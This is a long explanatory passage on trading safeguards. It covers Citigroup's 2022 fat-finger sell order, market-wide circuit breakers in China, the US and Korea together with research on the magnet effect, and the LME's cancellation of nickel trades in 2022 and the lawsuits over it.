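Citigroup's systems kept more than 99 percent of the mistaken order out of the market, but the $1.4 billion that got through was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

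The limits only partly explain why Citigroup sold so little, since $24.6 billion of orders had no limit holding them back. The algorithm also spread its sales over the rest of the day, according to how much of each stock usually trades at a given time. Because this schedule used past volumes, the algorithm did not speed up as trading grew heavier, unlike the program that sold 75,000 futures contracts in May 2010.

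An additional hard block, on the total value of a basket, would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never added it in London. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15 percent. Staff had raised this threshold from 5 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders. At 5 percent it would have suspended more, but it is unclear what value of sales that would have prevented.

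### Fourteen minutes to cancel

The orders began trading at 8:56:40. The team that normally watched for trouble was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, calling other trading desks and checking the news to find out why it was falling. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, 20 minutes after the selling had ended, and followed up four hours later.

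The trader found the mistake at 9:07, after opening a risk report for another reason. The report should have shown that the desk had a $1.075 billion bet on rising share prices from the client's trade. Instead it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, and the amount was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30.

The selling lasted just under 14 minutes, and for more than ten of them nobody at Citigroup knew there was anything to stop. Staff spent the last three and a half minutes finding and cancelling the order. At the average rate of about $100 million a minute, Citigroup sold roughly $350 million in that time. A faster kill switch would have prevented some of those sales, but a better alarm would have prevented more of the total by alerting staff earlier.

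Cutting off the whole desk would have been a poor substitute, because it would have stopped the mistaken sales and also any sales the desk needed to hedge the client's trade. With $1.075 billion unhedged, every further 1 percent fall in the market would have cost Citigroup nearly $11 million.

Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, a press release from the exchange, says that Nasdaq's Nordic markets quickly noticed the fall and identified Citigroup as the largest seller. But when they tried to call the person Citigroup had registered as head of trading, that person no longer held the job. It took several calls and messages to find someone in charge, and the exchange learned the reason for the selling only about an hour after it had stopped.

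Share indices fell about 8 percent in Sweden, 7 percent in Finland and 6.5 percent in Denmark, and returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes. Fortune (2022) reported that the fall briefly took €300 billion off the value of shares across Europe. Citigroup said it had "identified the error and corrected it" within minutes. It had cancelled the rest of the order by then, but other people now owned the shares it had already sold.

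Citigroup applied to have trades cancelled about four hours after the fall. Nasdaq reviewed the trades and saw no reason to cancel them, according to a statement quoted in investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022). Nasdaq had found no fault in its own systems. Its decision covered only its Nordic markets, but Citigroup had sold shares in 13 countries. Citigroup's loss of $48 million, or 3.4 percent of everything it sold, suggests that most of the trades elsewhere also stood.

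The fines came to more than the trading loss. The FCA imposed £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, although the PRA's penalty also covered weak controls going back to 2018. The German regulator fined Citigroup's European unit €12.975 million for inadequate trading limits and controls (BaFin, 2024). Nasdaq's exchanges in Stockholm and Helsinki added fines of SEK 6 million and €350,000.

Citigroup changed its limits within two weeks of the error. It cut the hard block for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, returned the price-move threshold to 5 percent, and added a $4 billion hard block on whole baskets in London. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, almost three times what Citigroup sold that morning, would still pass the basket limit, so the single-stock limits or the people watching the alerts would have to stop it.

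## Halting the whole market: China in 2016, the United States in 2020, Korea in 2026

Share prices fell steeply in China in January 2016, in the United States in March 2020 and in South Korea during 2026 because many investors wanted to sell at once, often in response to real bad news. No single firm had caused the falls, so a kill switch would not have helped, and the exchanges halted the whole market instead.

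All three countries' rules measure how far a share index has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Market and index | First halt | Second halt | Trading ends for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, CSI 300 (January 2016) | 5%, for 15 minutes | None | 7% |
| United States, S&P 500 (since 2013) | 7%, for 15 minutes | 13%, for 15 minutes | 20% |
| South Korea, KOSPI | 8%, for 20 minutes | 15% | 20% |

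The CSI 300 covers 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and the KOSPI covers South Korea's main share market. In the US, each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. In Korea, the index must stay below the threshold for a full minute before trading stops, according to NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026).

### Arguments for and against a halt

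Investors sometimes sell only because they expect others to sell first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this to a run on a bank. A halt interrupts the run by giving buyers time to arrange funds and everyone time to check rumours.

Investors who have borrowed also need time to meet margin calls, which are demands for more cash when prices fall. Suppose an investor borrows $600,000 to help buy $1 million of shares, and her lender caps the loan at 60 percent of the shares' value. If the shares fall 8 percent to $920,000, the cap drops to $552,000 and she must find $48,000. If she cannot, the lender has to sell $120,000 of her shares to bring the loan back within the limit. That pushes prices down further and leads to margin calls for other investors. A twenty-minute halt may give her enough time to send the money.

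But if she had planned to raise the $48,000 by selling shares in another company, the halt stops her from selling those too, and she may get less for them when trading resumes.

Investors who see a halt coming may sell early to avoid being trapped. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed that this could make price swings larger, and that traders might move from the main market to a smaller one, which would then have the larger swings. Trading in Korean shares could also move elsewhere. UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026) notes that US funds holding Korean shares may keep trading while Seoul is halted. The halt of 15 October 2026 began at 12:38 p.m. in Seoul, or 11:38 p.m. in New York, during the hours of the overnight sessions that US exchanges planned to start that December.

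Most theoretical work finds that stopping trade does more harm than good, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, although Kodres and O'Brien (1994) describe cases in which price limits help. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, a pause has little benefit in a model where investors always understand what is happening.

### How the prospect of a halt can lower prices

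*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models how investors behave when they know that the market may close. The final version, with Hao Xing as a fourth author, appeared in 2024.

The model covers one trading day. Two groups of investors disagree about how much a share will pay out at the end of the day, and the optimists borrow to hold more shares. If the price falls a set percentage below its starting level, the share market closes for the rest of the day.

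Without this rule, the price lies between the two groups' valuations, closer to that of the richer group. The optimists can manage their debt because they can sell some shares whenever bad news arrives. Once the market has closed, they can't, and a low payout could leave them owing more than they own. Investors in the model never accept that risk, so the optimists must repay all their borrowing before the market closes. To do this, they must sell shares to the pessimists, who will not pay more than they think the shares are worth. So when the market halts, the price equals the pessimists' valuation, however little money they have.

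Suppose the rule closes the market at $90, and the optimists have nine tenths of the wealth. After some bad news, the optimists think the share is worth $100 and the pessimists think it is worth $90. The share would trade at about $99 without the rule, but with the rule it falls to $90 and the market closes, even though everyone's opinion of the company is the same in both cases.

The optimists start selling before that point, as a halt becomes more likely. Near the threshold, each piece of bad news lowers the price both by reducing the expected payout and by making a halt more likely. Volatility rises, and the price is more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without the rule. This is called the magnet effect, and it is weak when the price is far from the threshold. The extra volatility is greatest when the pessimists hold little of the wealth, because the price then has the furthest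 to fall to reach their valuation.

So if regulators choose a threshold by counting how often the market fell that far before the rule existed, they will underestimate how often it will halt trading.

Greenwald and Stein argued in 1991 that halts improve trading because they let information reach more investors. Their theory differs from the newer one mainly in what investors know. In the model by Chen and colleagues, all news is public and nobody is confused about prices, so a halt has drawbacks but hardly any chance to help. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they would need to add private information and confusion about prices to measure the benefits. The final version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), found that a circuit breaker could make investors better or worse off overall. It does more harm when they trade mainly to share risk than when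 they trade mainly on irrational beliefs.

In the 2017 model, the market also closes for the rest of the day. A 15-minute halt keeps investors from trading for much less time, so it should affect prices less.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced its circuit breaker after a severe fall in share prices in 2015. On Monday 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the CSI 300 fell 5 percent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7 percent and the market closed for the day. On Thursday 7 January the index passed both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The authorities suspended the rule indefinitely that day.

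The two thresholds were so close that a further fall of 2.1 percent after the first halt would end trading for the day. In the US, the index would have to fall another 6.5 percent to reach the second halt, and in Korea another 7.6 percent. Chinese investors who had not sold before the first halt could expect to have only a few minutes to sell before the market closed until the next morning.

US exchanges had made a similar mistake in 1997. Their own *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) mentions that traders may have sold after that year's first halt because the thresholds were close together and the market might close for the day.

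The magnet effect could explain the speed of the second fall on 4 January, but so could continued selling on bad news. Studies of Chinese trading give mixed results. Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, found that when a halt was close, index futures were no more likely to fall than before and volatility stayed stable, but sudden price jumps became more likely. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports a much stronger effect in a small group of stocks that hit their own upper price limits. By one measure, the pull of those limits grew six-fold as the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold.

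Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, thinks China's threshold was too tight. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he told Vereckey that such a volatile market needs a wider limit than the US has, because otherwise fairly ordinary news will stop trading.

### Four US halts in March 2020

The US market-wide halt had not been triggered since 1997. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, it was triggered four times in ten days. Each halt began when the S&P 500 was down 7 percent, and each lasted 15 minutes.

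| Date | Halt began | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt. On 9 March it first recovered to 5.5 percent below the previous close, then lost the gain. On 12 March it also rose before falling again. On 16 March it reopened lower and recovered during the day, but fell in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August. On 18 March it fell for some time before a late rally. Investors who had to sell soon after the halt on 16 or 18 March could therefore get less than just before it.

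The halt on 16 March began one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 shares had opened on their listing exchanges. This was possible because the index provider had switched to calculating the index from prices on all venues, after the index understated the market's fall in August 2015.

The process was automatic for shares. A data processor checked the index every second, and the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities. Stopping related markets took longer. The options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades they had reported after the halts began. CME learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped its futures by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in those minutes, and CME cancelled none of them.

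The MWCB Working Group, made up of the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulatory body and advisers from six large financial firms, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It measured several things:

- Every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.
- For the three morning halts, the opening and reopening auctions together had about as much volume as a normal opening auction in January.
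- Quoted prices moved less from second to second after the reopening, and settled near the level of other days in that turbulent spring.
- In most groups of securities, more of the single-stock pauses after reopening came from rising prices than from falling ones.

The volume figures are good evidence that the halts did not drive buyers and sellers away. The volatility figures are weaker evidence that they calmed prices, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which is often the most volatile part of the day. Prices would probably have settled somewhat anyway. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as the index approached the threshold, and told Vereckey that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

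On the three mornings with early halts, futures had already hit their overnight limit of a 5 percent fall, so traders could not see whether shares were about to open 7 percent down. CME raised the overnight limit to 7 percent in October 2020. It also began reopening futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares, to give share traders a price to go by. The share market's thresholds stayed the same, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made them permanent. Exchanges must now send the SEC an analysis within six months of any market-wide halt.

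### Testing for the magnet effect

In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee proposed raising the first US threshold from 7 to 10 percent, partly because of China's experience. The MWCB Working Group rejected this after looking at the days in March 2020 when the S&P 500 came close to a threshold, because it saw no sign that the thresholds had pulled prices towards them. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent without reaching the first threshold at 7. On 16 March it fell 12.18 percent without reaching the second at 13. On the other three halt days, it stopped falling somewhere between 8 and 10 percent.

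This is a weak test. The magnet effect only makes a halt more likely, so a few near misses do not disprove it. To detect it, researchers have to know whether prices fell faster near the threshold than they would have without one.

Chen and colleagues tested their model of how markets behave near a halt threshold using E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to the nearest threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading grew heavier, and sharp falls became more likely. These results agree with the model. But markets are usually more volatile when they fall a long way, even where no halt is possible. And the index came within one percentage point of a threshold only in March 2020, so the most relevant evidence comes from a single crisis.

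The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, studied detailed trading data for the same month and found the opposite, that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Its members run the halts, so it has an interest in that result. The early halts also left very little normal trading to study, only a second of it on 16 March.

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found that economists still disagreed about circuit breakers after nearly three decades of research. A different trigger might reduce the volatility that halts add. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which halts triggered by a set level of volatility add less than halts triggered by a set price. Chen also wants regulators to look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. CME's stop logic already does something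 similar by responding to a shortage of buyers rather than the size of the day's fall. But a fixed percentage is easier for investors to understand and for exchanges to apply immediately.

### Korea's year of halts

By 6 November 2026, South Korea's exchange had halted its main market ten or eleven times that year. Yonhap's Korean report, in 세계일보's *코스피, 8%대 급락에 서킷브레이커…20분간 매매중단후 재개*, described that day's halt as the 11th of the year and the 17th ever. Yonhap's English report, in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, described it as the tenth of the year.

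Eleven is more likely to be right. The Korea Times' *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (2026) described the halt of 26 June as the fifth of the year and the 11th ever, so six came before 2026. If the November halt was the 17th ever, it was the 11th of the year. The English-language count was already one lower by 15 October, when *코스피·코스닥 동반 ‘서킷’… 하이닉스 -11%·삼성전기 -16% 폭락* (이, 2026) reported ten halts and The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026) reported nine.

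The halts are frequent partly because the KOSPI is concentrated in two companies. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI computers, account for more than half of the index, according to International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. If they made up exactly half and each fell 12 percent, they alone would take the index down 6 percent. The other companies would then need to fall only 4 percent on average to trigger a halt in the whole market.

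Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar. If futures on an index of 200 large companies stay down 5 percent for a minute, the exchange suspends computer-driven programme trading for five minutes, while other investors keep trading. On several of the worst days, the exchange triggered a sidecar first and the market still fell to the 8 percent threshold.

During a market-wide halt, investors can cancel orders but cannot place new ones. A ten-minute auction follows before normal trading resumes. The index behaved very differently after different halts:

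| Date in 2026 | Index at the halt | Later that day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Down at least 8% | Low of −12.65%; −9.65% at 2 p.m. |
| 26 June | Down at least 8% | Closed at −5.81% |
| 15 October | −8.00% | Closed at −7.57% |
| 6 November | −8.52% | Closed at −6.02% |

The figures for 4 March come from The Korea Herald's *Kospi, Kosdaq tumble for 2nd day on Iran war jitters*. A halt did not always stop the selling for long. The exchange halted the market on 28 July and had to halt it again the next day.

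On 15 October, the exchange halted the KOSDAQ, its market for smaller companies, at 12:23 p.m. and the main market 15 minutes later. Some investors who could no longer sell shares in smaller companies may have sold shares in larger ones instead, which would fit Subrahmanyam's theory. But the same bad news about chipmakers was hurting both markets, and the main market had been falling since the morning, so the timing is only weak evidence that the first halt contributed to the second.

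The recoveries on 26 June and 6 November do not by themselves show that the halts helped. A halt begins only after an unusually large fall, and prices often regain part of such a fall without a halt, as US shares did on 6 May 2010. The Korean government also held an emergency meeting on 6 November, so any rise that followed could have come from the meeting as much as from the halt.

The answer also depends on the time chosen for comparison. The KOSPI stood at 4,924.61 when trading stopped on 6 November. An investor who could not sell then and sold at the close got about 2.7 percent more. If she had waited until 20 November, she would have got 1.1 percent less than at the halt, because the index closed that day at 4,869.96, according to The Standard's *South Korean shares hit 10-month low as chipmakers slump* (2026).

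A better test would compare days when the index fell just past 8 percent with days when it fell almost that far. Even then, fear of a halt might have affected prices on the days without one. Seventeen halts, many of them in the same few months, are also too few for a firm answer.

### US markets in November 2026

US shares fell sharply in the same AI sell-off, but they do not appear to have triggered a market-wide halt in autumn 2026. The S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent on Friday 20 November, according to International Business Times' *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026). A halt requires a fall nearly twice that size. An Associated Press story carried by AM800 CKLW, *Tech stocks wane a day after a Huang rally*, reports that this ended one of the index's worst weeks since the 2008 financial crisis and does not mention a halt.

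On Monday 23 November, prices rose so fast before the opening that trading in Nasdaq-100 futures paused. The chipmaker Nvidia had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) says the futures reached CME's 7 percent upper limit at about 9:20 a.m. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site, and its headline wrongly attributes the halt to Nasdaq.

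International Business Times' *Nasdaq Rockets 7% in Massive Tech Rebound as Nvidia Soars* confirms a brief halt but does not give the limit. A different safeguard could have caused the halt. Under the 2020 rules, described in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stock limit rules halted Nasdaq trading as futures soared*, trading pauses for two minutes after a rise of 3.5 percent within an hour, while the 7 percent limit caps the price. It is therefore uncertain whether the futures reached 7 percent. The market-wide halt for shares applies only to falls, so it could not have stopped the rally that followed.

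## London nickel, 2022: a day's trades cancelled by decision

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had no automatic trading halt when the price of nickel more than tripled between Friday 4 March and Tuesday 8 March 2022. Its managers suspended trading that Tuesday morning. Less than four hours later, they cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. Many of the buyers and sellers had known what price they were agreeing to, whereas the penny trades of 2010 were mistakes.

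### Short positions and margin calls

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the world's main market for industrial metals. Its most heavily traded nickel contract is a future for delivery in three months. A nickel producer can sell these futures to protect itself against a fall in the price. This gives it a short position, which loses money if the price rises.

LME Clear, the exchange's clearing house, is the central counterparty to every trade, so it has to pay if one side fails to. To protect itself, it collects margin (cash or other collateral) from its clearing members, the firms that deal with it directly. The members collect margin from their customers.

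Suppose a company has sold futures on 10,000 tonnes of nickel at $25,000 a tonne. If the price rises to $48,000, buying them back would cost $230 million more than it sold them for, and its clearing member must pay LME Clear that amount. The company's own nickel has risen in value, but the company cannot meet a margin call with metal it has not yet sold. If it cannot find the cash, it has to buy futures to close its position. That pushes the price up further and leads to bigger margin calls for others with short positions. Traders call this a short squeeze.

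The price of nickel began to climb after Russia, a large producer of the metal, invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 4 March nickel rose 7.4 percent, while aluminium rose only 0.2 percent. Fear of sanctions cannot explain most of that difference, because Russia also produces a lot of aluminium.

Newspapers focused on Tsingshan, a Chinese nickel user with a large short position, but an independent review commissioned by the LME found several such companies. In *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2023), the High Court judges Swift and Bright called this review the most authoritative guide to what had happened. Each of the ten largest short positions was spread over five members on average, and three of the ten consisted entirely of private deals outside the exchange. Neither the LME nor any single member could see how much nickel these companies might have to buy.

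### Monday: record margin calls and no price limit

The table combines prices and times from the court judgments and from the FCA's 2025 notice on the LME.

| London time | Nickel price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 1:00 a.m. | $29,770 | Trading opens |
| Monday, 1:14 p.m. | $46,850 | The price then falls by $6,000 in 23 minutes |
| Monday, 5:00 p.m. | $48,078 | Official close |
| Tuesday, 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Overnight staff switch off the price bands |
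| Tuesday, 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | Peak |
| Tuesday, 7:30 a.m. | Just above $80,000 | Managers meet and decide to suspend trading |
| Tuesday, 8:15 a.m. | | Trading stops |

LME Clear called for a record $5.1 billion on Monday morning. Three clearing members paid late, and one of them still owed money at the end of the day. By 2:00 p.m., LME Clear had called for more than $7.4 billion and stopped making calls that day, partly because its managers worried that the calls were adding to the stress.

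Several members asked for a price limit or a circuit breaker. A committee with emergency powers discussed a limit at 4:00 p.m. and decided against it. The committee thought a limit might stop the price from responding to real news, and it expected the price to fall when the market reopened. It instead capped how much extra buyers could pay for almost immediate delivery. This did not limit the price of the three-month contract, which was the one that was soaring.

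### Two people in Hong Kong

From 1:00 to 7:30 a.m. London time, only the LME's trading operations staff in Hong Kong, usually a team of two, monitored its electronic market. They could adjust the price bands but could not suspend trading. The managers who could suspend it were off duty in London, though the staff could phone them.

The LME had two kinds of price band. One limited the price gap between consecutive trades, and the other, wider band limited how far the price could move over a longer period. The wider band had never constrained trading in any metal until the early hours of Monday. The Hong Kong staff responded by widening it from $2,350 to $6,000.

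The staff did this because they had been trained to see the bands as a way to catch typing errors and faulty algorithms. When the bands blocked orders that traders intended, the staff thought the bands were in the way. Staff in London had the same view and switched the nickel bands off several times on Monday. When staff in Hong Kong asked whether to consider a circuit breaker, because the Shanghai exchange had just used one, London staff replied, "we don't do a circuit breaker at the LME I believe".

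On Monday evening, nobody told the Hong Kong team that managers feared defaults or asked them to phone if the price kept rising. The team sent email alerts during the night to mailboxes that nobody was reading. At 4:49 a.m., with traders complaining about rejected orders, the team switched off the price bands. The price rose by $41,365 in the next 79 minutes. At one point, two consecutive trades eight seconds apart differed by $5,300.

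The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, woke at about 5:30 a.m. and saw the price. By about 5:50 he had concluded that the market was disorderly, but trading continued for almost two and a half more hours while managers conferred and drafted a notice. Reuters' *US fund Elliott can appeal London court decision on LME lawsuit* (2023) says the suspension that followed was the LME's first in the nickel market since 1988.

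The High Court concluded that switching off the price bands had no real effect, because traders could tell staff that their rejected orders were intentional. The FCA, which interviewed the Hong Kong staff, found that switching them off let the price rise much faster than would otherwise have been possible. At $6,000 an hour, the most that the wider band then allowed, the price could have reached only about $68,000 by 6:08 a.m. But the staff had widened the bands whenever they blocked genuine orders and would probably have done so again, so the bands could have slowed the price only if the LME had left them alone.

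The FCA did not find that the bands could have prevented the disorder. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) quotes the LME making this point in its defence.

### The nine o'clock meeting

At 7:24 a.m., LME Clear circulated a calculation of the next margin call. At a nickel price of about $80,000, members would have to pay $19.75 billion by 9:00. Managers expected at least five members to default and thought four others might.

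A clearing house takes over the positions of a member that defaults. LME Clear could have taken over large short positions and had to buy nickel to close them, which would have pushed the price up further. The members also traded copper, aluminium and other metals, so their defaults would have affected those markets too.

At 9:00, Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives met remotely to decide what to do about the trades made since midnight.

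| Option | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Keep the trades and base margin on their prices | Several members might default |
| Keep the trades but base margin on Monday's close | LME Clear might hold too little collateral |
| Keep the trades but change their prices | The two sides might never have agreed to the new prices |
| Cancel the trades | None that the meeting thought decisive |

The second option deserved more attention than it got. Shortly before the meeting ended, LME Clear calculated that it would require only $750 million in extra margin. Adrian Farnham, LME Clear's chief executive, still thought members might default, and he was unwilling to let trades stand at $80,000 while collecting margin as if nickel were worth $48,078.

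But LME Clear used Monday's close for margin after the cancellation too. If nickel was really worth $80,000, LME Clear held too little collateral against the older short positions, and cancelling the trades that were evidence of that price did not change this. Farnham's position makes more sense as a legal one. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (Males, 2024) explains that a clearing house must collect margin based on up-to-date prices. Once the LME had cancelled Tuesday's trades, Monday's close was the latest price it recognised.

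Chamberlain cancelled everything since midnight because nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly. He went back to Monday's close, which the judgment calls the "last known good state". The cancellations included trades made soon after 1:00 a.m. at around $50,000, only a few percent above that close.

The LME could cancel trades easily because the contracts still had three months to run and nobody had delivered any metal. It emailed its members lists of the trades to reverse. The FCA later valued the cancelled trades at $13.4 billion in total.

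### Whose money it was

Many of these trades were deliberate on both sides, unlike clearly erroneous trades. Companies with short positions bought at $80,000 because they feared that waiting would cost them more, and the sellers sold because they knew the price was extraordinary.

One of the sellers was Elliott, a US hedge fund. In the third quarter of 2021, it predicted that nickel would rise and bought options to purchase it for $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne. On 8 March 2022, it sold nickel at several times those prices.

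Suppose a fund has an option to buy 1,000 tonnes of nickel at $25,000 a tonne. It sells 1,000 tonnes at $80,000 a tonne to a company that needs to close a short position it opened at $25,000. The exchange then cancels the trade, and both sides later trade again at $48,000.

| | Fund's profit | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The trade stands | $55 million | $55 million |
| The exchange cancels it | $23 million | $23 million |

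The cancellation moves $32 million from the fund to the company. If the price had risen to $100,000 after the cancellation, the company would have lost $20 million more than under the original trade, and the fund would have gained the same amount. So the LME's decision was not certain to help the short sellers, but it did free them from purchases they had made at the highest prices in the market's history.

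The market had also needed these sellers, because too few traders were willing to sell as the price rose, according to the LME's independent review. Fear of having trades cancelled, which trading firms also reported on 6 May 2010, could keep even more sellers away in the next squeeze.

### Elliott and Jane Street go to court

Elliott claimed $456 million in lost profits, and Jane Street, a trading firm, claimed about $15 million. Both argued that the LME had acted beyond its powers. UK law exempts exchanges from damages for regulatory decisions made in good faith, unless those decisions breach human rights, so the firms also argued that the LME had taken their property in breach of the European Convention on Human Rights.

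The LME relied on a rule that let it cancel any trade where it "considers it appropriate". The firms accepted that it had been right to suspend trading, but challenged the cancellation on several grounds:

- The rule did not cover a case like this one.
- The LME had heard from members who feared default but had not consulted the traders who would lose from a cancellation.
- Chamberlain had not investigated the cause of the price rise. A short squeeze was a rational explanation for it, so the market was not disorderly.
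- The LME could have kept the trades and based margin on Monday's close.
- It should at most have cancelled trades made after the market became disorderly.

The High Court rejected all of these arguments in November 2023. No law or LME rule defines an orderly market, so the judges asked only whether Chamberlain had used a reasonable test. He had asked whether anything in the world economy, politics or the supply of nickel could explain the gap between the futures price and the value of the metal. The judges found his test consistent with guidance from the international body of securities regulators, which lists large imbalances between buyers and short sellers as one possible cause of disorder. Chamberlain therefore did not have to find out why the price had risen, which had taken the independent review months.

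The judges also accepted that the decision was urgent. Nickel trading had stopped, but members were still trading other metals, and their counterparties needed to know whether those members were about to default. If the LME had consulted Elliott and Jane Street, it would have learned only that they wanted to keep their profits. The judges also gave weight to the firms' choice to trade under rules that allowed cancellation.

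The firms had agreed to a rule that let the LME cancel trades, but the rule did not say at what price or how long after a trade the LME could do so. Traders could not use it to work out which sales were safe from cancellation, as US share traders can under rules with fixed percentages.

Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024, while Jane Street did not appeal. The Court of Appeal reached the same result partly for different reasons. According to the law firm Freshfields, it relied less on the firms' contracts and more on whether the LME had followed the general principles of public decision-making in a "once in a generation" event. City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* quotes the court's finding that the law required the LME to have a power to cancel trades after extreme price moves.

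Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that the appeal judges agreed with Elliott that its agreed trades were property, because the trades had clear economic value. But this property had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel, so the LME had not infringed Elliott's rights by using that power.

Elliott then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The court refused on 29 January 2025, according to the LME, because the appeal raised no arguable point of law (Financial News' *Elliott denied LME nickel crisis appeal at Supreme Court*). The refusal ended the case in the UK courts.

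### The fine and the 15 percent limit

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for inadequate controls, training and published policies. The fine, the FCA's first against a recognised investment exchange, was reduced from £13.2 million because the LME settled early. The FCA did not challenge the decision to cancel the trades. It did criticise the LME for taking until 19 May 2022 to report that staff had switched off the bands, although senior managers had known since about 9 March. The LME had kept no reliable record of how its staff had changed the bands.

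When nickel trading resumed on 16 March 2022, the LME limited daily price moves to 15 percent above or below the previous day's close. If this limit had applied earlier, the price could not have passed $33,257 on Monday or $38,246 on Tuesday, and it would have taken nine trading days to reach $101,365. The LME also improved its live monitoring and began to require weekly reports on private deals so that it could see large positions outside the exchange.

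If the price reaches its limit during a squeeze and nobody will sell, a company with a short position cannot close it and may face another margin call the next day. But the limit gives the company time to borrow money or negotiate with its creditors, and gives the exchange time to find out who is in trouble.

### Would an earlier halt have been enough?

Supporters of the LME's decision can point to the $19.75 billion margin call that LME Clear would have had to make if the trades and their prices had stood. That was more than two and a half times what it called for on Monday, when two members had already said they were out of cash. It is hard to believe that everyone would have paid. It is less certain that cancellation was the only way to avoid this, because nobody tested the option that needed only $750 million.

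The critics have a stronger case about the hours before the meeting. The cancellation returned the market to Monday's close. If the LME had kept nickel closed on Tuesday morning, the market would have been in the same position without any trades to cancel.

Managers had reasons not to halt trading on Monday evening. They believed that fear of sanctions was driving the price, and worried that a halt would only delay an even bigger jump. A halt would also have shut out customers who needed to trade. But managers knew by then that a further rise could cause several members to default, and they told the FCA they would look at the price again between 8:00 and 9:00 the next morning.

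Managers could have taken a less drastic step by telling the Hong Kong team to phone them if nickel rose 10 percent above Monday's close, to about $52,900. The price had passed that level by 2:54 a.m. Elliott made its first trade almost an hour and a half later, at 4:23 a.m., so a halt before then would have prevented its entire $456 million claim. Jane Street had been trading since 1:37 a.m., so the LME might still have had to decide whether to cancel that firm's earliest trades, but those were at much less extreme prices.

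An earlier halt would also have reduced the margin call. The $19.75 billion call reflected a rise of about $32,000 a tonne. If margin grew in proportion to the price, a 10 percent rise would have required about $3 billion. Members who were short of cash would still have had difficulty paying that, so a halt might not have prevented every default.

The power to cancel trades is therefore useful as a last resort when other controls have failed. But the LME needed it in 2022 largely because of its own decisions, and the traders who lost their profits had no part in those decisions.

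### Trust and trading afterwards

Jane Street said that traders should be able to rely on an exchange to respect trades made in good faith (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). The FCA found that the events of 7 and 8 March had undermined confidence in the LME's market, but it did not separate the effect of the cancellation from that of the price spike and the week-long closure. Its notice gives no figures for trading volume after the market reopened.

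Even a large fall in volume would not prove that the cancellation drove traders away. The LME kept nickel closed during Asian hours until March 2023, which removed about a third of the trading day. The new price limits could also have reduced trading, and some companies may have given up short positions after seeing how much margin they could owe. A better test would compare how much nickel traders offered for sale during price rises before 2022 and after the cancellation. If they offered less afterwards at the same distance from the previous close, that would suggest the cancellation had made them afraid to sell.

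## Ethereum, 2016 and 2025: reversal without a central operator

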